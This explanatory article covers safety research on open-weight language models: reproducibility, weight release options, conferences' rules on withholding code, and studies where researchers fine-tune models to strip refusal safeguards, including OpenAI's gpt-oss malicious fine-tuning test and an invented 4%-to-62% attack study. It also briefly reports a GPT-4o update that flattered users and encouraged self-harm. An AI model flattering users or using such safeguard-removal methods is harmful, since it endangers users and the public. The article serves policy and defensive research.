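# Withholding code in safety research on open-weight AI models: release policy and reproducibility

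## What a study of an open-weight model can publish and what it can hold back

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Safety researchers study how such models behave, which dangerous tasks they can help with, and how well their protections hold once other people control them. Some of the material these studies produce would also help someone misuse the model. Researchers therefore often publish the paper but withhold material such as attack code, harmful prompts or a modified copy of the model, which leaves others with less to check the paper against. Conferences ask authors about withheld material in their paper checklists, and researchers disagree about what an author who withholds something owes the reader.

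### Weights, safeguards and further training

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it uses to predict the next word of a text. A training program sets them by repeatedly feeding the model text, measuring how far off its predictions are, and adjusting the weights slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training or after a later modification. Anyone with a checkpoint file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking permission.

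Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. This is one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Another is filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

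Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this laborious. They add that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

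Instead of releasing a model's weights, a provider can host the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, which lets it keep control of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Nobody can recall those copies. A website can stop offering the file, which makes it harder to find, but copies on private machines keep working and their owners can share them.

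A developer also has no central way to monitor how people use a downloaded model. The provider of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Users of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests, and can switch off any filter for harmful content that the developer supplies.

No one can patch a flaw in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release, the company could neither add protections nor revoke access if attackers retrained the models for harm. Developers have to weigh this when they decide whether to release weights, and it also complicates disclosure for researchers who find a weakness.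 With a hosted model, a researcher can report the problem, wait for the fix and then publish the details. With an open-weight model, waiting does not protect the copies already in circulation, because a method that works against them today will still work in five years.

### Why a fixed model suits research

The same permanence is an advantage for science. A team that saves a checkpoint in 2026 can give it to a sceptic in 2030, who can then test the same model. Hosted models offer no such assurance. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe a versioning problem in which a finding holds reliably only for the version tested, while providers change versions, sometimes without notice. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June whether given numbers were prime, the scores of the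 two releases differed by as much as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked the accuracy of hosted GPT models over 18 months and recorded a sharp shift within a single day in November 2024, after OpenAI changed the service behind one of them.

Providers now routinely retire hosted models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026 and found 20,575 that used a hosted model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these relied on at least one version that its provider had deprecated, which in OpenAI's usage means the company has announced the model's retirement but still serves it. About a third relied on a version already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every model they had used from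 those three companies was gone. Vague reporting makes the problem worse, since only 14% of the mentions gave an exact version. In biomedicine, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that for 41.6% of model mentions, the retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication.

The advantage depends on having the file, though, and a researcher can study an open-weight model without it. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ran eight open models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Sarkar also could not prove that the service was running the weights it listed under each model's name. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if the licence allows it, to store a copy they can share. Even then,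 two laboratories may get slightly different answers from the same checkpoint, because hardware, software versions and numerical precision all affect a model's output.

### Reproduction and replication

Researchers can check a published result in two ways, and scientific bodies disagree on what to call them. Here, a reproduction gets a study's results again using the authors' own artifacts, and a replication gets consistent results using artifacts that someone else built independently. An artifact is anything a study produces or uses besides the paper itself. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a policy of the main international computing society, gives software, scripts, input data and raw results as examples.

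ACM awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. Its current definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" match the ones above, but until 2020 it had them the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped the terms to match other fields but left existing badges unchanged, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "Results Reproduced" badge means today. Barba (2018) had already found that some disciplines made no distinction between the words and that, among those that did, different groups used them in contradictory senses.

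The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines a reproduction as reusing the original data and code, and a replication as collecting new data on the same question. IJCAI's *Reproducibility*, the guidance of a large AI conference, uses "reproducible" more broadly. Under it, every result should be at least "reproducible in principle", which a paper can achieve without any code if it describes the method well enough for others to program it themselves. ACM would call a successful attempt of that sort a replication. A paper that withholds its code can therefore count as reproducible under one body's definition but not under another's.

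### An invented study and its artifacts

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and makes the safety claim that its safeguard survives further training. To test this, a university team downloads the model, trains it further on a collection of harmful examples, and gives 500 harmful test prompts to both the original and the modified checkpoint. A second language model acts as judge, following written instructions to mark each answer as harmful or not.

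The original checkpoint gives a harmful answer to 20 prompts and the modified one to 310. This raises the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the judge finds the harmful output sought, from 4% to 62%. The team concludes that the safeguard does not survive the modification.

The team and its numbers are made up, but this type of study is real and needed. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas the best defences that other researchers have tested failed after several hundred training steps. Steps and examples are different units, so the two figures can't be compared exactly, but they still suggest that a defence looks stronger when its own inventors test it.

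At the end of the project, the team has a paper and eight artifacts. Each can help someone check the result, and each can also help someone who wants a model without safeguards, though occasionally hardly at all.

| Item | What a checker gains | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Paper text | The claim, the design and the conditions under which the result should hold | The news that the safeguard fails, and a rough idea of the effort involved |
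| Hyperparameters (training settings, such as the number of steps) | A way to repeat the training closely, and to see whether the result depends on one choice of settings | Fewer failed attempts |
| Training code | Sight of bugs and of choices that the paper leaves out | A working tool, ready to run |
| Harmful training data | Knowledge of what the model learned from, and of any overlap with the test | Harmful text, and material for retraining other models |
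| Test prompts | The same test to run again, and a chance to see whether the requests were truly harmful | A list of harmful requests, of little use without a model that complies |
| Modified checkpoint | The very model that the team scored, with no retraining needed | A finished model with its safeguard gone |
| Raw outputs | Each answer, to score afresh | Any usable instructions in the answers |
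| Judge instructions | The standard by which an answer counted as harmful | Very little |
| Numeric scores | The means to redo the averages and error margins | Almost nothing |

A checker would need nearly everything in the table to reproduce the study, but can replicate it with the paper, the public model and the willingness to write new code and gather new harmful data. If the replication then gives 15% where the original gave 62%, the first team may have made a mistake, or the two set-ups may have differed in a detail missing from the paper. The checker cannot tell which from the paper alone.

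Details of this kind can change a study's conclusions. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of six defences against harmful retraining, reports that Qi and colleagues re-examined two of them. The original conclusions did not hold up when they repeated the attack with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the chance elements in training), or changed the training software, the settings, the wording around the prompts or the data. A list of hyperparameters would have covered only some of these changes, and a reader can inspect the training software fully only in the code. *TamperBench* (2026) describes the field as in "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success.

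A partial release is often not enough to reproduce a study. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used language models. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the published results. The 18 studies had no dangerous material to withhold, so some of what is missing from safety papers may be missing because of ordinary untidiness.

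Releasing the training code mainly saves a misuser time. The marginal risk of the release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what is already possible, depends on what is already public. *TamperBench* comes with an open-source toolkit that includes a range of attacks. Another script of a familiar type adds little to that, but a new method that needs far fewer resources could add a lot.

Whether to release the harmful training data is harder to judge. Someone checking the result has a strong reason to want it, because if some of the 500 test prompts closely resemble the training examples, the 62% partly reflects memorization, and the safeguard may have held better on unfamiliar requests. For a misuser, getting the data might be the main obstacle, or it might take an afternoon. Casper and colleagues leave open how much needing such data hinders attackers.

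Someone checking the study can use the modified checkpoint to test the team's measurements without repeating the training, and so find out whether a disagreement comes from the training or from the scoring. But publishing the checkpoint amounts to releasing a second open-weight model with the protection already off, and the team could not recall it, just as the developer could not recall the first. Someone who wanted to misuse the model also wouldn't need to know how to train one.

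Raw outputs tend to get less attention than code, but Sarkar's experience suggests that they deserve more. After the hosting service withdrew half the models, Sarkar could still redo several analyses from 293 saved outputs, and thought that half the paper would have been "unfalsifiable" with summary tables alone. The saved outputs also showed that about one in five of the items the models had marked as copied from the input matched nothing in it. Sarkar's outputs were harmless, but in the invented study, the 310 answers that would best settle whether the judge was right are also the most likely to contain something dangerous.

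Publishing the judge instructions and the scores carries little risk and helps readers decide how far to trust the headline figure. If the 500 prompts were a random sample and the judge never erred, the standard error of a proportion p over n prompts would be √(p(1−p)/n), here 2.2 percentage points, for a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. But judges do err, and the wording of a prompt affects the answer. Sarkar cites work by Messing in which simple standard errors were 40 to 60% too small because they ignored both problems. Correcting for an error of that size would widen the team's margin to between 7 and 11 points. The rise from 4% to 62% is much larger than that, but a claim that one safeguard beats another by 8 points might not hold. Scores for each prompt would also show whether the 310 failures are spread across all topics or concentrated in one, such as fraud, where the safeguard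 may have been weak before anyone retrained the model.

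## How developers and governments decide whether to release model weights

A developer can keep a trained model on its own computers, publish everything others would need to rebuild it, or choose something in between. This choice determines what outsiders can study and how much control the developer keeps.

### The options between hosted access and full release

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls |
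|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers to their requests, and sometimes a way to fine-tune the model on the developer's machines | Who uses the model, which version they use, and when access ends |
| Sandbox | Room to experiment in a closed environment, without a copy of the weights | The weights, and the limits of the environment |
| Gated download | A copy of the weights, once the developer has approved them | Who receives the first copies |
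| Weights only | A copy for anyone who wants one | The licence |
| Weights with training data and code | The means to rebuild the model and to see what it learned from | The licence |

Developers release most "open" models as weights only. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, point out that outsiders can adapt such a model but can't rebuild it without the training data and code. The licence gives the developer little control over how others use the model. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes. Publishing the data and code as well would help scientists most, but Özcan and colleagues warn that this would also make the model easier to retrain for harm.

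In a gated download, the developer shares model weights only with approved researchers, as UK Biobank does with health records. Any of them can then pass the file on. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later.

Engineers are also looking for ways to let people run a model without giving them all of it. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This is slow because the two parts have to communicate for every word, and nobody knows how hard it would be for users to reconstruct the hidden part of a large model. Developers could also distribute the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

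In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step while monitoring the effects. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code. It released the larger versions in May, August and November of that year, while outside researchers studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

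By then OpenAI was no longer the only one with such a model. In August 2019 two graduate students from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, built from OpenAI's description with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the weights had therefore delayed anyone with that budget by about six months. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since the lack of observed misuse could mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

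### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before that release, OpenAI ran the most thorough test that any developer has described for an open-weight model. Developers had usually measured how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests only the released model, whereas a determined attacker would retrain it first. They therefore retrained the model themselves, as an attacker would, and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

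The team trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The team compared the scores with those of OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a "High" level of capability, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below this level in both fields, so a retrained gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably fall below it too. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone could already get by tricking a hosted model. The team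 also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add anything to what people could already download.

In biology, retraining brought refusals close to zero and raised many scores. The retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

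Retraining barely improved gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the gain was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused these tasks, and that it mostly failed because it managed its time poorly and used its tools clumsily, which extra security training did little to fix.

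On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. The team concluded that a release might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public but would not substantially advance it. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

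The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and retraining could raise the three rivals' scores too. The comparison with the High level is less reliable. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and Wallace and colleagues accept that a better attacker might get more out of the model. The weights will also remain available, so an attacker in 2030 will be able to use methods developed since 2025.

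Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer relies only on the study's method, checking that its model adds little risk beyond previous models, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

OpenAI published the study's design and scores but not the retrained models. It described the retraining only in outline, and argued that at this level of detail the benefit of openness about the process outweighed the help to attackers. Some of the training data and tests were also internal, so an outside team can't reproduce the study. With the public weights and a large enough budget, the team could attempt a replication, but if it got lower scores, it would not know whether OpenAI had overestimated the risk or had been better at retraining its own model.

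### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyberattack material

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro by trying to make the model less dangerous before anyone could download it. It launched the model as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

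*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training was expanded, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security-related material in the general training text and in the practice tasks of a later training stage. For the open release, it removed this material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

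Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A model passes a task if it manages to run code of its own choosing on the target within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports four scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
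| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The model that people can now download is still far better at exploiting software than the one Moonshot released in July.

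Moonshot defends the release by saying that others had already reached this level of cyber capability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Moonshot's figures, the model would have overtaken DeepSeek's without the removal of hacking ability, but the released version stays below it. The company also said that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months, and that open weights help defenders check old software that seldom gets a security review.

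The comparison with hosted models is the weaker part of this defence. Providers keep control of hosted models, so equal scores do not mean equal risk. The 81% figure also measures the model as it shipped, not how much of the lost skill someone could restore by retraining, which OpenAI had tried to find out for gpt-oss.

Few developers publish a comparison of a model with and without a safeguard, and Maier suggests that others should report the same comparison. Outsiders can run the released model on their own exploit tasks, but to confirm what removing the training data achieved, they would also need the checkpoint trained with that data. Publishing that checkpoint would defeat the purpose of the removal.

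### A proposal for tiers, and what is missing for it

OpenAI and Moonshot each set their own standard and judged their own model by it. Özcan and colleagues object to this because it gives inconsistent results. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4, a hosted model, because the model might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That month DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, and the new version outscored Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. That measure did not cover weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common test existed to check this.

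One proposal sorts models into tiers of openness based on evidence of their safety. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers would get access, through a gated download or a sandbox. A model that no arrangement made safe enough would stay closed. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long to write.

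The proposal leaves the thresholds open, so it isn't yet clear where a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs. It also depends on nearly everyone taking part, because restricting other developers achieves little if one publishes a comparable model. Özcan and colleagues therefore call for the institutes to coordinate across borders. Keeping some models closed could also hold back open science or concentrate power in a few companies, as Casper and colleagues note.

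Tiers would also need safeguards and tests that mostly don't exist yet. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, grouped under training data, training methods, testing, staged deployment and tracing models after release. Several directly affect whether a developer could prove that a model belongs in an open tier.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is a promising safeguard, but its effects are unpredictable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that it greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. Wallace and colleagues found almost no effect in gpt-oss, which did about as well on biology tests as a sister model trained on roughly twice as much biology text. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely report them. They also doubt that filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work,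 since both draw on much the same knowledge, and the modest effect in Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with that. Even successful filtering leaves a gap, because a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook passage.

Tests of tampering are at an early stage. Most research has examined fine-tuning, although other kinds of modification can also weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that running thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that survives them is not necessarily strong. Tracing a model after release is hard because common modifications can erase the watermarks that developers build into weights. Determining which models on Hugging Face descend from which others would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

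Developers publish little about safeguards for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, one per organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss report included tests of harmful retraining, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, a staged release or ways of tracing copies. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but for most of these models there is no published evidence of what happens once somebody retrains them.

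### Laws that treat open weights differently

The European Union's AI Act partially exempts general-purpose models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public and whose licence lets anyone use, modify and share them. Developers of these models do not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-weight model can fail to qualify because of its licence. The Hugging Face download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists the company's own licence, so whether the model qualifies would depend on that licence's terms.

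The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code recognises that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

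China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models and deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that bear more directly on release. AsiaOne reported that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. If the draft passes as written, weights already on the internet would stay there, but a Chinese developer might need a licence before publishing a new model that falls under one of the listed technologies.

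The United States has mainly encouraged open release. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded a 2023 executive order that had set safety standards and reporting duties for developers of advanced models. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged developers to publish open-weight models, partly so that the world would build on American models. The main federal guidance on managing AI risks, from the standards agency NIST, is voluntary.

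American officials test open-weight models, including foreign ones. In July 2026, a centre within NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model and the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Forkast dates the assessment to 23 July and the release of K3's weights to 27 July. Neither institute has the power to block a release, so they could only warn people about the model.

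### What remains for researchers to decide

By the time a university team studies an open-weight model, the developer has made the largest decision, which is to release the weights. If the team publishes its code, it adds to the risk the developer created. Wallace and colleagues assumed before the release of gpt-oss that attackers could remove the model's refusals, so publishing code that only removes them adds little risk. A team that elicits a dangerous capability the developer's tests missed has more to consider before publishing its code.

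The team's work is also more valuable when the developer's technical report contains no test of harmful retraining. An outside study may then be the only evidence that governments and users have, and they need some way to tell whether it is right. However, Casper and colleagues report that several major developers do not consistently promise to refrain from legal action against good-faith safety researchers, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

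Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A safety study uses a tiny fraction of that, so the team could usually post a modified checkpoint without having to test or document it for a regulator. A university team usually has only its own judgement and the questions on a conference's submission form to guide the decision, whereas OpenAI had an advisory group to review its evidence before it released gpt-oss.

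## What conferences ask of authors who withhold code or data

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Other researchers review each submission, area chairs weigh the reviews, and program chairs make the final decision. A team that wants to publish a study of an open-weight model without its code must meet the rules of the conference it chooses, and these differ widely. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to give a reason for withholding code but doesn't specifically assign anyone to approve it. At the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference, a paper can be rejected because the reviewers do not accept the reason.

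### The NeurIPS checklist

In 2019 NeurIPS started a reproducibility program with a code submission policy, a community-wide challenge to reproduce results, and a checklist. A year later it added compulsory statements on broader impacts and a separate ethics review. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains how the organisers then built on both to create a single paper checklist. They wanted authors to think about, and at least document, a paper's weaknesses and possible harms, with as little extra work as possible. In 2021 authors could answer "no" without a justification and could leave the checklist out of the published paper. NeurIPS has since tightened both rules.

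The NeurIPS 2026 checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. The conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers see the answers, and the final version appears with the paper, so readers can see why the authors withheld code or data.

NeurIPS tells reviewers to treat the checklist answers as one factor among several. It generally prefers a "yes" but calls a "no" "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification. Its two examples are that error bars would have taken too much computing and that the authors could not find a dataset's licence. Neither concerns misuse, so authors who withhold code they consider dangerous have no example to follow, and reviewers have little to judge their reasons against.

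In **Question 4, on reproducibility**, authors state whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, as far as this affects the main claims. The question applies whether or not they provide code and data, and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably. The conference does not require code, only "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions, access to a hosted model, a checkpoint, or another route that suits the research. Authors may limit access to a closed model, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

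Detailed instructions are enough for a "yes", although someone who follows them with new code and new data is attempting a replication rather than a reproduction. A safety team can therefore withhold every artifact and still answer "yes" if its description is complete. But a description that lets a sceptic rebuild the experiment also lets a capable misuser rebuild it. If the team leaves key steps out of the text as well, it can't honestly answer "yes". It would be hard to answer "yes" for OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which described the retraining only in outline and relied partly on internal data and tests.

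NeurIPS explicitly lets authors answer "no" to Question 5 of its paper checklist, which covers open access to data and code. Reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark. This rule should protect a study showing that a safeguard fails, because its contribution is the finding, but it may not protect a paper whose main contribution is a new attack toolkit or a collection of harmful test prompts.

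Authors who can provide scripts for only some of their experiments should say which experiments lack them and why. This guideline is useful for safety papers because it lets readers tell which figures they can regenerate and which they have to take on trust.

Questions 6 to 8, on settings, error bars and computing, are routine but become more demanding when the code is missing. Authors can usually give the full training settings in either the code or an appendix, so a team that withholds its code must use the appendix. It also has to explain what its error bars cover, such as different random seeds, because readers cannot rerun the experiment to find out.

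For question 8, authors report the compute used in each experiment and say whether the whole project needed more, for instance for failed runs. In a study that defeats a safeguard, the total compute is part of the finding, because a safeguard that fails after one small run is weaker than one that fails after forty large ones. Without the code, readers depend on the authors to tell them how much compute it took.

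**Question 10: broader impacts.** Authors discuss the possible benefits and harms of their work and point out any direct path to harmful use. In NeurIPS's example, authors who improve the quality of generative models can fairly mention deepfakes, but those who present a general method for training neural networks don't need to. Research on removing safeguards has a direct path to misuse, so its authors have to discuss that risk.

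Authors can also describe ways to reduce the harm. The examples include gated release of models, publishing defences along with attacks, and monitoring for misuse. Withholding code is not among the examples, but an author could reasonably present it as a mitigation.

Question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist, on safeguards, asks authors to describe how they protect released data or models that have a high risk of misuse, such as through terms of use, restricted access or safety filters. It doesn't mention code or ask why anything was withheld. A team that withholds a modified checkpoint has no release to protect, so it might answer "N/A". However, under the guidelines "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risks, which doesn't fit a checkpoint that the team considers too dangerous to publish.

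Question 13, on documenting new datasets, code and models, also applies only to what authors release. The justification under question 5 is therefore the main place to explain a decision to withhold, and it has room for two sentences. Authors can continue in an appendix, which has no page limit, but NeurIPS describes appendices as optional reading for reviewers, so reviewers may not read the full reason.

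### The Code of Ethics and the power to reject

In question 9, authors confirm that their research follows the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, or explain the special circumstances that required a departure. Under the Code's clause on responsible release, printed in the handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), authors should put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. For an open-weight model, that presumably means telling the developer, who can correct the next release and any safety claim about the current one.

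A separate clause requires every submission to include enough information to reproduce its results. Authors can meet this requirement by describing the code or by releasing the code, data or weights. Under the Code, authors who release an artifact should also include what outsiders need to examine it, such as software versions and hyperparameters.

Authors can comply with both the release clause and the reproducibility clause if they can safely publish enough detail for others to reproduce the work. If the details needed to reproduce it are the ones that make the method dangerous, they have to choose between the clauses, and the Code has no rule for which takes priority.

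A reviewer or area chair who suspects a violation can send the paper to an ethics committee. The committee comments, the authors can reply, and the ordinary reviewers take the exchange into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but program chairs can in extreme cases, regardless of scientific merit. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication, and its penalties include revoking a paper's published status and informing the authors' employers.

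The handbook gives, as one example of a clear ethical concern, a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method, meaning the method's potential for harmful as well as beneficial use. The reviewer can then ask for a revision or recommend rejection. These powers are aimed at research that might cause harm, so authors who publish too much have more to fear from them than authors who publish too little.

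Withholding code is more likely to hurt a paper through its overall score. On the six-point scale NeurIPS reviewers use, inadequate reproducibility is one of the flaws typical of a 2 ("reject"), and exceptionally strong reproducibility is one of the strengths typical of a 6. Reviewers cannot reject a paper merely because the code is missing, but they can lower its score if they can't tell what the authors did.

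Authors can reduce that risk by showing the code to reviewers, who must keep it confidential and use it only for the review. The upload limit of 100 megabytes is ample for training code and a few hundred prompts, but far too small for a checkpoint with billions of parameters. Reviewers don't have to look at the uploaded material. NeurIPS also asks authors to explain why if their code is not complete and executable, and its examples are again practical: special hardware and software libraries that are not free.

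### The invented study's answers, done badly and done well

Suppose the team from the invented study, which raised a model's attack success rate from 4% to 62%, submits its paper to NeurIPS. The team withholds the training code, the harmful training data, the modified checkpoint and the raw outputs. It publishes the scoring script, the judge instructions and the score for each prompt, and shares the test prompts with anyone who accepts its terms of use.

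| Question | Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes. The paper contains all necessary details. | Yes. Section 3 and Appendix A give the model version, training settings, random seeds, selection of training examples and judge instructions. Others can replicate the result with their own code and data, but cannot reproduce it exactly. |
| 5. Data and code | No. We withhold code and data for safety reasons. | No. We withhold the training code, training data, modified checkpoint and raw outputs because together they would give unskilled users a working model without its safeguard; Appendix B compares each item with what is already public. The items we share let readers reproduce the 4% result but not the 62% result. |
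| 9. Code of Ethics | Yes. We followed the Code. | Yes. We reported the weakness to the developer 60 days before submission, following its disclosure procedure (Appendix C). |
| 10. Broader impacts | Yes. Our work makes AI safer. | Yes. Section 6 explains that users and regulators can stop relying on a safeguard that fails, and that misusers learn of the failure too. It also acknowledges that a skilled reader could rebuild the attack from our description. |
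| 11. Safeguards | N/A. We release no models. | Yes. Users must accept terms before downloading the test prompts, which come without answers. We release no model or training data. |
| 13. New assets | Yes. See the repository. | Yes. Appendix D describes the sources, topics and known gaps of the test prompts, and states the licence. |

The poor answers are in the right format and might get past a busy reviewer. But they don't point to the relevant sections of the paper, which NeurIPS asks authors to do for each "yes", and they contradict each other. Under question 5 the team says its material is too dangerous to share, but its "N/A" under question 11 means that the paper poses no risk of misuse. A reviewer also has nothing to dispute in "safety reasons", since the phrase doesn't identify the dangerous item or who it would help.

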